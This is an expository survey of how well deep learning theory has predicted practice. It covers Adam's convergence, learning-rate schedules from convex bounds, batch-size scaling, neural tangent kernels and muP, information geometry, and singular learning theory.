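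Their counterexample has one parameter between −1 and 1, and losses that are straight lines with slopes 3, −1, −1, repeating forever. The slopes add up to 1, so the best choice is −1. With $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 0.1$, Adam settles into this cycle:

| Slope | $v$ after the update | Movement, in multiples of $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 |

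The steep slope raises $v$ just when a large step would help. Each cycle moves the parameter by $+0.68\eta$ until it reaches +1, the worst possible point.

Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected method that never lets $v$ fall, but most engineers kept using Adam. They rarely set $\beta_2$ near 0.1. With the common setting of 0.999, $v$ barely changes within a cycle, and the same three losses move the parameter by about $-0.52\eta$, in the right direction. The counterexample did correctly imply that a large $\beta_2$ is safer.

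*Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) points out that the counterexample to Adam's convergence relies on a problem chosen after the settings, whereas engineers start with a problem and then tune the settings. That paper and its successor, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026), prove that the original Adam does converge if $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1 for the problem at hand. In general, though, it may only get near a flat point without ever reaching it, and it can still diverge with bad settings.

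Kingma and Ba's own claim cannot be repaired. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) proves that every fixed choice of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ fails on some sequence of losses, even when the slopes are all between 1 and 3 in size. Neither the false theorem nor its refutation showed whether Adam would train large networks well.

### A convex bound on a problem that isn't convex

Engineers usually change the learning rate during training. A cosine schedule lowers it along half a cosine wave. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule raises it during a short warmup, holds it constant, then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown. People found both schedules by trial and error.

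Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared such schedules with a theorem that Aaron Defazio and colleagues had published in 2023. It covers gradient descent with random batches on a convex loss. Let $D$ be the distance from the starting point to the best parameters, let $G$ be a limit on the typical size of the gradients, and let $\omega_t$ be the fraction of the run's total learning rate that falls on step $t$. If the overall level of the learning rate is tuned as well as possible, the expected loss after $T$ steps exceeds the minimum by at most

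$$DG\sqrt{C} \qquad \text{where} \qquad C = \omega_T + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\frac{\omega_k^2}{\omega_{k+1}+\cdots+\omega_T}$$

Each step's share is squared and divided by the share still to come. A big step near the end is therefore costly, because little training remains to average out its noise. For a run of 50,000 steps without warmup, the formula gives:

| Schedule | Bound, in multiples of $DG/\sqrt{T}$ |
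|---|---|
| Constant | 3.52 |
| WSD, cooldown in the last 20% | 2.16 |
| Cosine | 2.06 |
| Linear decay to zero | 2.00 |

The bound assumes a convex loss and plain stochastic gradient descent, but a network's loss isn't convex, and the language models in the comparison were trained with a variant of Adam. Even so, when Schaipp and colleagues plotted the bound over the course of training, it closely resembled real loss curves, including the sudden drop when the learning rate starts to cool down in a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule. Those curves had already been observed, so this was an explanation after the fact.

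They then used the bound to predict, before extending training, how much to lower the learning rate. They had tuned a WSD schedule for 50,000 steps on models with 124 million and 210 million parameters. According to the bound, they should multiply the learning rate by 0.525 to train for 100,000 steps, or by 0.375 to train for 200,000. Doing so lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving the rate unchanged. Getting the same gain from longer training would have taken about 6% more steps for the shorter extension and 7.25% more for the longer one.

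The bound also implied that the best learning rate for linear decay is about twice the best rate for WSD with a 20% cooldown. A search over learning rates for the smaller model found almost exactly this ratio. The linear schedule reached a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for WSD. These gains are small, but they took almost no extra effort. Schaipp and colleagues say they "have no explanation" for why the convex theory fits.

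Other work supports the theory's prediction that the excess loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (2026) checks this against the training runs behind the language model Chinchilla, which included models with up to 12.56 billion parameters. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) uses the same curve to predict later losses from early ones in a training run of 500 billion tokens. Both papers first have to fit the curve's constants to data.

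The bound gets the common comparison between cosine and WSD wrong. It ranks cosine first, but Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova (2026), in *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules*, found that WSD ended with the lower loss. This held for both Adam and a newer optimizer, Muon, in a model with 124 million parameters, and for Muon in one with 720 million.

They attribute this to layers in language models that rescale the numbers passing through them, so the output depends mostly on the direction of a group of weights and hardly at all on its length. Weights tend to grow during training, and once a group has doubled in length, an update of the same size turns it only half as far, so a constant learning rate acts like a falling one. Graldi and colleagues proved a similar bound for rotations, with the same $C$, and used a model of how the weights grow to calculate each schedule's rotations. This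 gave the right order in all three cases.

They also tested the explanation by holding the weights' length fixed. WSD then did worse than cosine and linear decay, as the uncorrected bound predicted. They also calculated new schedules for Adam and Muon before training, tuning only the overall level, and these beat all three standard schedules. This is unusually good evidence for a theory that, even after the correction, rests mainly on the false assumption that the loss is convex.

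A rival theory, presented in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025), starts from a simpler kind of model whose training mathematicians can analyze exactly. The paper fitted its equation to a loss curve from one learning-rate schedule and predicted the curves for cosine and WSD. For a model with a billion parameters, the schedule it calculated to be best resembled WSD and beat the three schedules used for comparison. The convex bound would have picked linear decay, which wasn't among the three.

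### Learning rates for larger batches

Larger batches let more chips share the work of each step, but they call for a different learning rate. (Changing a network's width does too, and those rules come from the theory of infinitely wide networks.)

For ordinary gradient descent with random batches, the usual rule is to multiply the learning rate $\eta$ by $k$ when the batch becomes $k$ times larger. Over $k$ small-batch steps, the parameters move by $\eta$ times the sum of $k$ gradients. If the parameters barely change during those steps, a single step on the combined batch uses about the average of the same gradients. The average is $k$ times smaller than the sum, so the learning rate has to be $k$ times larger to produce the same movement.

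In 2017 Priya Goyal and colleagues at Facebook used this rule to train an image network on ImageNet in an hour. They increased the batch size from 256 images to 8,192 and the learning rate from 0.1 to 3.2, with almost no loss of accuracy. They had to raise the rate gradually at the start, when the parameters change too fast for the argument to hold. Accuracy fell when batches were much larger than this.

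With Adam, the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size. When random noise dominates the gradients, $\sqrt{v}$ mostly measures the noise, which is $\sqrt{k}$ times smaller in a batch $k$ times larger. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ therefore makes the useful part of each step $\sqrt{k}$ times bigger, and multiplying the learning rate by another $\sqrt{k}$ brings the total increase to $k$. For a batch 16 times larger, the learning rate should be 4 times larger, not 16. Sadhika Malladi and colleagues derived this rule more carefully in 2022, along with matching changes to $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and confirmed it on image and language models.

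Both rules depend on noise dominating the gradient, which stops being true as batches grow. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI derived a formula for ordinary gradient descent that covers both cases:

$$\eta_{\text{best}} = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $B_{\text{noise}}$ measures how noisy the gradients are, and $\eta_{\max}$ is a ceiling that depends on the curvature of the loss. If $B_{\text{noise}}$ is 1,000, increasing the batch size from 10 to 20 nearly doubles the best learning rate, but increasing it from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the rate by only 5%. For Adam, Shuaipeng Li and colleagues found in 2024 that the best rate can fall as the batch grows past a certain size.

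Christopher Shallue and colleagues at Google ran the most thorough early test in 2018. They tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size on a range of tasks, and neither the linear nor the square-root rule held consistently. Changing the batch size during a run is even harder to analyze. The theory in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), which assumes infinitely small steps, can't fully explain the resulting loss curves.

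## What did the mathematics of infinitely wide networks predict?

Engineers often enlarge a network by widening it, which means putting more units in each layer. This changes the best learning rate, as larger batches do, and searching for it again on a network with billions of parameters takes too much computation. The study of infinitely wide networks produced a rule for calculating the new rate. An earlier, better-known theory of such networks described a kind of training that real networks mostly don't go through.

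### Two ways to add up ten thousand units

Each unit in a wide network adds up thousands of numbers, and a sum of many small random terms is more predictable than the terms themselves. Simon and colleagues compare this to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many molecules and then apply to ordinary amounts of gas. In 1994 Radford Neal showed that the outputs of an infinitely wide network with one inner layer and random weights follow a joint bell curve. Others later extended this to deep networks. These results apply only to networks before training. How a network behaves during training depends on how its output is scaled.

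Suppose the inner layer has $n$ units, each with a response $h_i$ of 1 or −1, and the output is the sum of $a_i h_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If the weights $a_i$ also start as random ones and minus ones, most of the sum cancels, leaving about $\sqrt{n}$, so the output starts at about 1 at any width. Training moves the weights in a coordinated way, so their changes don't cancel. At a width of 10,000, moving every weight by 0.01 changes the output by 1, because $10{,}000 \times 0.01 / 100 = 1$. At a width of a million, 0.001 is enough. The weights that feed the inner units also need to move less as the width grows, so in the limit of infinite width the network learns while its internal representations stay as they were at the start.

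Dividing by $n$ instead makes the starting output shrink toward zero as the network widens, and every weight has to move by 1 to change the output by 1, whatever the width. Changes of this size also alter the units' responses, so the network still learns features.

The same switch works in finite networks. Simon and colleagues repeated a 2019 experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and others, in which a network with 200 inner units learns to imitate one with three. The units' weights grew and lined up with the three target directions when the network's output had a small multiplier. When the multiplier was 300 times larger, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

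### The neural tangent kernel

If the parameters stay close to their starting values $\theta_0$, a straight-line approximation describes the network well:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

One step of gradient descent on squared error then changes the output for an input $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = \eta \sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big) \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

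where $y_i$ is the correct answer for training example $x_i$. The function $K$ is a kernel, a measure of how similar two inputs are. Each training example pulls the output at $x$ in proportion to its own remaining error and its similarity to $x$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in the infinitely wide limit this kernel no longer depends on the random starting weights and stays constant throughout training. Training a network becomes kernel regression, an older and much better understood method.

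With a fixed kernel, one can calculate the error on new data. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, break the function to be learned into basic patterns. The kernel gives each pattern an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and the larger it is, the more easily the network learns the pattern. With $P$ training examples and no noise or regularization, pattern $i$ has a "learnability" of

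$$\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the number that makes all the learnabilities add up to $P$. If the function contains an amount $v_i$ of pattern $i$, the average squared error is about

$$\frac{P}{P-\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i^2}\,\sum_i (1-\mathcal{L}_i)^2\, v_i^2$$

Suppose there are six examples and 15 patterns, five with an eigenvalue of 4 and ten with 0.25. Then $\kappa = 1$, and the learnability is 0.8 for each of the first five patterns and 0.2 for each of the other ten, for a total of $4 + 2 = 6$. The factor in front is $6/(6-3.6) = 2.5$. If the function is one of the five favored patterns, the error is $2.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.1$. If it is one of the other ten, the error is $2.5 \times 0.8^2 = 1.6$, which is worse than the error of 1 from always answering zero.

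Peter Sollich derived an equivalent formula by 2001, long before anyone connected it to neural networks, so it predicted the behavior of wide networks in advance. Simon, Dickens and colleagues found that learnabilities add up to the number of training examples, exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks. The formula's derivation isn't rigorous, because it replaces the kernel's features with random numbers drawn from a bell curve. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the formula to kernels that learn a task from examples included in the input. The formula works well there except on one-dimensional data, where the bell-curve assumption fails.

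### Real networks need less data

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared an image network with its own kernels at telling dogs from horses. In each case the error fell as a power of the number of training images, but the powers differed:

| Learner | Exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
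| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Kernel from the network's own starting weights | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The network still outperformed the infinite-width kernel when Vyas and colleagues changed the width, learning rate or batch size within the usual ranges. They had scaled the network so that it was certain to converge to the kernel as its width grew. When they widened it with the number of images fixed, its test error fell at first and then rose toward the kernel's.

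The theorem was therefore correct for infinitely wide networks, but the assumption that ordinary networks are close to that limit was wrong. The limit applies when a network is much wider than its number of training examples, and in practice there are nearly always more examples than units.

For some tasks, the kernel may do worse than finite networks even with more data. *Is deeper better?* (2020) describes classification tasks that finite networks learned but the kernel almost completely failed to learn. With a small enough learning rate, the networks' error approached the kernel's, so large learning rates seem to help networks learn features.

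One response is to keep the kernel and add corrections. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, treat feature learning as a departure from the infinite-width limit that grows with the ratio of depth to width. Vyas and colleagues found that corrections of this kind, using higher-order terms calculated at the start of training, didn't match real networks either. Simon and colleagues say that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model, may be nearly linear, so the uncorrected kernel may still be useful there.

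### Is wider better?

In 2018 several groups worked out the $1/n$ limit for networks with one inner layer by tracking the distribution of all the units instead of each unit separately, a method physicists call mean-field theory. By 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu had a version for networks of any depth. They proved that, within a broad family of scalings, any scaling that keeps the network's values finite and lets its output change during training leads to either a fixed kernel or feature learning, but not both. The scaling that lets every layer learn as much as it can is called the maximal update parametrization, or muP.

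The two limits imply that if feature learning matters for a task, widening a network should eventually hurt performance under the kernel scaling but not under muP. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained transformers under muP at widths from 256 to 32,768 with the same settings. Except during one brief stretch, wider models did at least as well as narrower ones throughout training.

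Real networks are closer to the feature-learning limit on some tasks than on others. According to *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), networks of different widths trained on a simple image task made the same predictions on individual test images throughout training. On ImageNet and in language modeling, they agreed only early in training. Later the narrow networks did worse than the wide ones, and even averaging several narrow networks didn't match one wide network. The infinite limit therefore predicts the start of a language model's training better than the end.

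### The learning rate at width 8,192

The muP learning-rate rule follows from the same arithmetic of sums. A unit in a hidden layer receives $\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, where the $n$ inputs $x_j$ are each about 1 in size. There are two cases:

- At the start, the weights are random and the terms mostly cancel, so the sum is about $\sqrt{n}$ times the size of a weight. Weights of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ keep it near 1.
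- A training update to $W_{ij}$ is proportional to $x_j$. Multiplying it by $x_j$ again gives terms that all have the same sign, so the sum changes by about $n$ times the size of the update.

Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, however large the gradient is. One step therefore changes the input to a unit with $n$ incoming weights by about $\eta n$, so $\eta$ must be proportional to $1/n$ to keep that change the same at every width.

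Suppose a learning rate of 0.01 works best at width 256, where $\eta n$ is 2.56. At width 8,192, the same rate would raise $\eta n$ to about 82, and training would probably diverge. The new network is 32 times wider, so its rate should be $0.01/32$, or about 0.0003.

This applies to hidden layers. Under Adam, the rate for output weights also falls as $1/n$, but the rate for input weights, such as the vectors that represent words, stays the same. Lowering one rate for the whole network, as engineers often do, would prevent a very wide model from learning its word vectors properly. In attention, the product of a query and a key has to be divided by their dimension $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt{d}$, because training makes queries and keys line up.

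### From 40 million parameters to 6.7 billion

If the rule is right, engineers can find the best settings on a small model and rescale them for a large one. Yang and colleagues tried this on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They cut the width from 4,096 to 256, tuned the resulting 40-million-parameter model, and then trained the large model once with the settings they found. The tuning took 7% as much computation as the large run.

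The resulting model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the published GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues reported two flaws in their comparison. The rerun used a different form of attention by mistake, and the muP model used higher-precision arithmetic because it kept diverging at lower precision.

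A smaller translation experiment gave a cleaner comparison. The same computing budget was enough to test five settings on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. The typical translation score was 35.00 when the full model was tuned directly and 35.33 when the settings were transferred from the smaller model using muP. When the small model's settings were copied without muP, training diverged.

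This prediction does well on most of the four questions. The rule came before the test, it has an exact exponent, and the standard method gave a different answer. But the theory doesn't explain why tuning a small model is so useful. For it to be useful, the best learning rate has to settle at widths where the loss is still improving, since otherwise there would be no reason to train the larger model. Yang and colleagues called this early settling a puzzle. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few statistics of the weights settle quickly and roughly determine the best settings.

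### Adding layers

In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total. To keep the total stable as the number of layers $L$ grows, one can multiply each block's output by $L^{-\alpha}$. If the outputs are like random steps, $\alpha = 0.5$ is enough, but if they all point in the same direction, $\alpha$ has to be 1. In 2023 Yang and colleagues argued that $\alpha = 0.5$ works best in practice and that no value of $\alpha$ lets settings transfer across depth. Blake Bordelon and colleagues found that $\alpha = 1$ allows better learning in the infinite limit.

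Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, tested both values on language models with 2 to 128 layers. Only $\alpha = 1$ kept the best learning rate the same as depth changed, so Yang's pessimism about depth was wrong. Compared with ordinary muP, this version, called CompleteP, saved 11.8% of the computation for a 1.9-billion-parameter model of the best shape and 34.4% for a very deep one with 179 layers. They argue that the difference arises because with $\alpha = 0.5$ each layer stays close to its linear approximation, much as in the kernel limit.

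### Weight decay

The derivation of muP assumes that a layer's updates line up with its inputs but its weights do not. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this in language models and found that the assumption holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, the weights and the updates line up with the inputs about equally well at every width.

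The likely reason is batch size. In the infinite-width limit, layers are much wider than batches, but these models used about a million tokens per batch and had layers with at most 6,144 inputs. With batches this much larger than the layer width, most of the change in the output for one token comes from other tokens' gradients, which match that token only by chance.

Once the assumption fails, wide and narrow networks should change their weights by the same proportion at each step. Whether they do depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step. The weights eventually settle at a size where growth and shrinkage balance, and the proportional change per step is then

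$$\frac{|\Delta W|}{|W|} \propto \sqrt{\eta\lambda}$$

For a network 32 times wider, muP divides the learning rate $\eta$ by 32. If the weight decay $\lambda$ stays the same, the proportional change in the weights is 5.7 times smaller than in the narrow network, which is too small. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 32 cancels the reduction. Several groups had already found that learning rates transfer well only when $\lambda$ is increased this way, and Kosson and colleagues confirmed it on models with up to a billion parameters.

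muP's remaining effect comes early in training, when it keeps the steps of wide networks small. Kosson and colleagues got most of this benefit without muP by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start, although an ordinary linear warmup wasn't enough even when it lasted half the run. So muP's prediction was correct, but in long runs much of its success comes from a weight-decay setting that undoes muP. The learning-rate schedules based on convex losses also worked despite a false assumption, but researchers know much more about what makes up for the false assumption in muP.

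The rule is still useful. Kosson and colleagues list several openly documented language models whose developers used versions of muP and note that the GPT-4 report cites the work on muP.

### A critic changes course

In April 2026 LawrenceC, a writer on the forum LessWrong, responded skeptically to Simon and colleagues' optimistic paper. LawrenceC had also written *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, about the random-label experiments. In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC argued that researchers had mostly used the new theory to explain known results, with little practical benefit. LawrenceC considered muP the notable exception, but added that researchers could also find such rules by experiment or from toy models.

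Three days later, after talking with other researchers, LawrenceC partly recanted in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. One of those researchers, Dmitry Vaintrob, had objected that the earlier posts lumped very different theories together. LawrenceC had thought of muP as the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but it drew on years of earlier research, including work at Google Brain on how signals pass through random networks. LawrenceC now credited this tradition with "falsifiable predictions that have been confirmed in practice."

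I think the recantation was justified. Deriving muP's learning-rate rule takes little more than sums of random numbers, as the original review implied, but engineers could have done those sums years earlier and were still guessing at the settings for large models in 2022. Kosson and colleagues' findings weaken the case somewhat, because a confirmed prediction is less impressive when its main assumption fails for most of training.

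LawrenceC still thinks nobody has explained why gradient descent generalizes in networks with more parameters than data, why particular architectures work, or which features a network will learn. The post says that mean-field theory and muP address other questions. In the comments, LawrenceC called muP the main or only concrete application of deep learning theory and doubted that it matters much for AI safety.

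A commenter on the original review argued instead that the theory of learning is already sophisticated, so its trouble with large language models suggests we lack a theory of data. LawrenceC replied that generalization also depends on the network and how it is trained. The kernel formula illustrates both points, because its eigenvalues depend on the architecture as well as the data, and it predicts the error correctly only if we already know which patterns make up the function to be learned.

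## What have information geometry and singular learning theory predicted?

Two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions. Information geometry therefore measures the distance between models by how differently they predict. The statistician C. R. Rao proposed a distance of this kind in 1945, and the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari later applied it to neural networks. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe began developing in the late 1990s, studies parameter values that can change without changing the predictions.

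### How far apart are two coins?

Suppose one coin comes up heads with probability $p$ and another with probability $p+\delta$. For small $\delta$, the KL divergence between them is

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, I(p)\,\delta^2 \qquad I(p) = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

The Fisher information $I(p)$ of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ is 4 when $p = 0.5$ and about 101 when $p = 0.01$. After $n$ tosses, the observed share of heads typically misses $p$ by about $1/\sqrt{nI(p)}$. Getting this error down to 0.005 takes 10,000 tosses when $p = 0.5$ but only about 400 when $p = 0.01$. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 are therefore much easier to tell apart than 0.50 and 0.51, so information geometry places them much further apart.

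A network's Fisher information is a matrix $F$, and a small change $\delta$ in its parameters shifts its predictions by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$.

### The natural gradient

Ordinary gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss most for a given change in the parameters. In 1998 Amari proposed taking the step that lowers it most for a given change in the predictions. That means choosing $\delta$ to minimize $\nabla L\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2\eta}\delta^\top F\delta$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

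$$\delta = -\eta\, F^{-1}\nabla L$$

Take a program that believes a coin has $p = 0.01$ when half of the tosses are heads. The program could store $p$ itself or its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. After one step with $\eta = 0.001$, its new belief is:

| Stored number | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.0595 | 0.0105 |
| log-odds | 0.010005 | 0.0105 |

The ordinary step depends heavily on an arbitrary choice by the programmer. The natural step is the same either way, provided it is small.

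### Plateaus

When researchers trained small networks in the 1980s and 1990s, the loss often stopped falling for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Amari's explanation starts with two hidden units with identical incoming weights. The output then depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so many different parameters give the same function. These parameters are singular points, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ is zero in some direction.

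If two units have equal outgoing weights and slightly different incoming weights, $w+\delta$ and $w-\delta$, the first-order effects of $\delta$ on the output cancel, leaving an effect proportional to $\delta^2$. The gradient with respect to $\delta$ is then proportional to $\delta$, so it is close to zero while the units are nearly alike.

For example, suppose a model with one parameter $\delta$ outputs $\delta^2$, the target is 1 and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta^2-1)^2$. The ordinary gradient is $-2\delta(1-\delta^2)$. If the data have noise of variance 1, the Fisher information is $4\delta^2$, so the natural gradient is $-(1-\delta^2)/(2\delta)$, which grows in magnitude as $\delta$ shrinks. With a learning rate of 0.001, ordinary gradient descent takes about 2,000 steps to raise $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.5, while natural gradient descent takes fewer than 300. But from $\delta = 0.0001$,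 the first natural gradient step would jump to about 5, far past the solution at $\delta = 1$. Practical versions prevent such jumps with damping, which adds a small number to the Fisher information.

The geometry explained plateaus only after people had seen them. But Amari's 1998 suggestion that the natural gradient would shorten or remove them was an advance prediction. Later that year, Magnus Rattray, David Saad and Amari calculated how idealized two-layer networks train and found that natural gradient descent escaped the plateau much sooner than ordinary gradient descent.

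The prediction that ordinary training stalls has held up less well for large networks. Yuki Yoshida and Masato Okada noted in 2019 that plateaus seldom appear in modern deep learning, although theorists had come to regard them as inevitable. They traced the difference to the data. Plateaus are pronounced when the input varies by about the same amount in every direction, as theorists usually assumed, and fade when the variation is small and very unequal across directions, as in real images.

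### Does Fisher information make K-FAC and Shampoo work?

Nobody can use the full natural gradient on a large network. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of $F$ alone has a trillion entries. In 2015 James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced K-FAC, which approximates that part by combining two matrices of a million entries each. One, $A$, describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other, $G$, does the same for the gradients at its outputs. If $\nabla W$ is the layer's gradient, the step is proportional to

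$$G^{-1}\,\nabla W\,A^{-1}$$

K-FAC needs fewer steps than ordinary gradient descent. In 2019 Kazuki Osawa and colleagues used it to train a standard image network to 75% accuracy on ImageNet in 35 passes through the data instead of the usual 90.

In 2022 Frederik Benzing tested whether K-FAC works well because it approximates the natural gradient. He compared it with exact natural-gradient steps on networks small enough to calculate them. If the approximation explained K-FAC's success, the exact steps should have worked at least as well, but K-FAC clearly beat them. Benzing's evidence suggests that K-FAC works because it resembles ordinary gradient descent on neurons' outputs instead of on the weights. A simpler method based on that idea often did better than K-FAC.

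Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer introduced in 2018, also multiplies each layer's gradient by a matrix on either side. They derived it from regret bounds for convex losses, without using Fisher information. A version of Shampoo won one track of a 2024 competition run by the industry group MLCommons, finishing 28% faster than a tuned variant of Adam. Muon is close to a version of Shampoo that doesn't accumulate earlier gradients. Muon keeps the directions of a layer's gradient but gives them all equal strength.

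In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned Adam and competing optimizers equally carefully on language models. The fastest methods all treated a layer as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers, but their speedup over Adam shrank from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Using the matrix structure seems to help, but this gives little support to Amari's argument that predictions are the right measure of distance, because the exact version of his method performs worse than a crude version.

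### Many networks on one path

Information geometry has been more useful for measuring training than for speeding it up. In 2024 Jialin Mao and colleagues treated a network's predictions on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as a point in a space with 450,000 dimensions. They trained networks in more than 2,000 configurations, varying the architecture, size, optimizer and starting weights, and calculated the distances between the networks' points at many stages of training.

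Three dimensions accounted for most of the differences in distance. Networks with different architectures followed slightly different paths, but the choice of optimizer had little effect. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones but moved along it faster.

Two of Mao's coauthors, Mark Transtrum and James Sethna, had found similar flattened shapes in models from physics and biology years earlier, so they had some reason to expect this one, but nobody had derived it for neural networks. Mao and colleagues later derived it for linear models, where the low dimension comes partly from how unequally the inputs vary. Yoshida and Okada had found that this same property hides plateaus.

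### Counting good parameters

Watanabe's theory starts with a simple measurement, the volume of parameter space in which the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. Compare two losses, each with two parameters between −1 and 1 and a minimum of zero:

| Allowed error $\varepsilon$ | Area where $w_1^2+w_2^2 < \varepsilon$ | Area where $w_1^2w_2^2 < \varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
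| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

The first region is a disk of area $\pi\varepsilon$. The second is a cross around the two axes, because the loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, and its area is $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\big(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\big)$. Watanabe proved that for a very broad class of losses the volume follows

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{m-1}$$

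as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The power $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disk and ½ for the cross, whose extra logarithm means that $m = 2$. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, interpret $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the allowed error, already small, is halved.

If the loss curves upward in all $d$ directions, as with the disk, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. A network has many directions in which the loss doesn't change, so its $\lambda$ can be far smaller. Watanabe also proved that a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new data is about $\lambda/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For a network with a million parameters and 50,000 examples, the classical formula, $d/(2n)$, gives an excess loss of 10, which is as useless as the bounds that count parameters. If $\lambda$ were 500,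 the expected excess loss would be about 0.01.

A Bayesian learner keeps every parameter setting and weights each by how well it explains the data. The total weight near a minimum with loss $L$ is about $e^{-nL}$ times the volume in which the excess error is below $1/n$, or $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$ without the logarithm. The learner therefore favors the region with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda\ln n$$

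Suppose region A has a loss of 0.5 and $\lambda = 1$, while region B has a loss of 0.4 and $\lambda = 3$. With 50 examples, A scores 28.9 and B scores 31.7, so the learner prefers A, the simpler region. With 200 examples, A scores 105.3 and B scores 95.9, so the learner prefers B. The switch happens at about 90 examples. Researchers can easily look for sudden switches like this in an experiment, which isn't true of most of the theory.

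### From pentagon to hexagon

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) looks for a phase transition in a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Each input has two weights, which can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. At many of the points where the loss is flat, the tips of the arrows are the corners of a regular polygon.

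The network has 18 parameters. In the hexagon solution, rotating all the arrows together changes nothing, which leaves 17 constrained directions and $\lambda = 8.5$. In the pentagon solution, the sixth arrow vanishes and three more parameters become free, so $\lambda = 7$. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.048) than the pentagon (0.069).

The theory predicts that the Bayesian learner will switch from pentagons to hexagons at around 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled parameters with the right Bayesian weights, the switch came between 600 and 700. This is a good quantitative test because the coefficients came from algebra and the experiment could have contradicted them. But the prediction didn't need the hard part of Watanabe's mathematics, because counting free parameters gives the right $\lambda$ for both shapes.

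### Gradient descent is not Bayesian

Critics object that a theorem about Bayesian learners may not apply to real networks, which learn by gradient descent. The toy model gives evidence on both sides. In 400 training runs, gradient descent stalled at the polygon solutions that the theory identifies, and solutions with lower loss had higher estimated coefficients. But Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent move from a pentagon to a hexagon, a switch that the theory had predicted well for the Bayesian learner.

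They propose a weaker link, that every sudden change during ordinary training has a Bayesian counterpart, though a Bayesian change need not have a counterpart in training. They couldn't determine whether two of the eight changes they saw had Bayesian counterparts. The success of networks made by randomly guessing parameters also somewhat supports the proponents' view, because such guessing is a crude form of Bayesian learning.

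The theory also describes the limit of unlimited data. With finite data, terms the formula leaves out can determine which region is favored, and Chen and colleagues warn against giving much weight to the match below 400 examples. Language models train on a huge amount of data, but they also have billions of parameters, and no one knows how much data is enough for the formula to be accurate.

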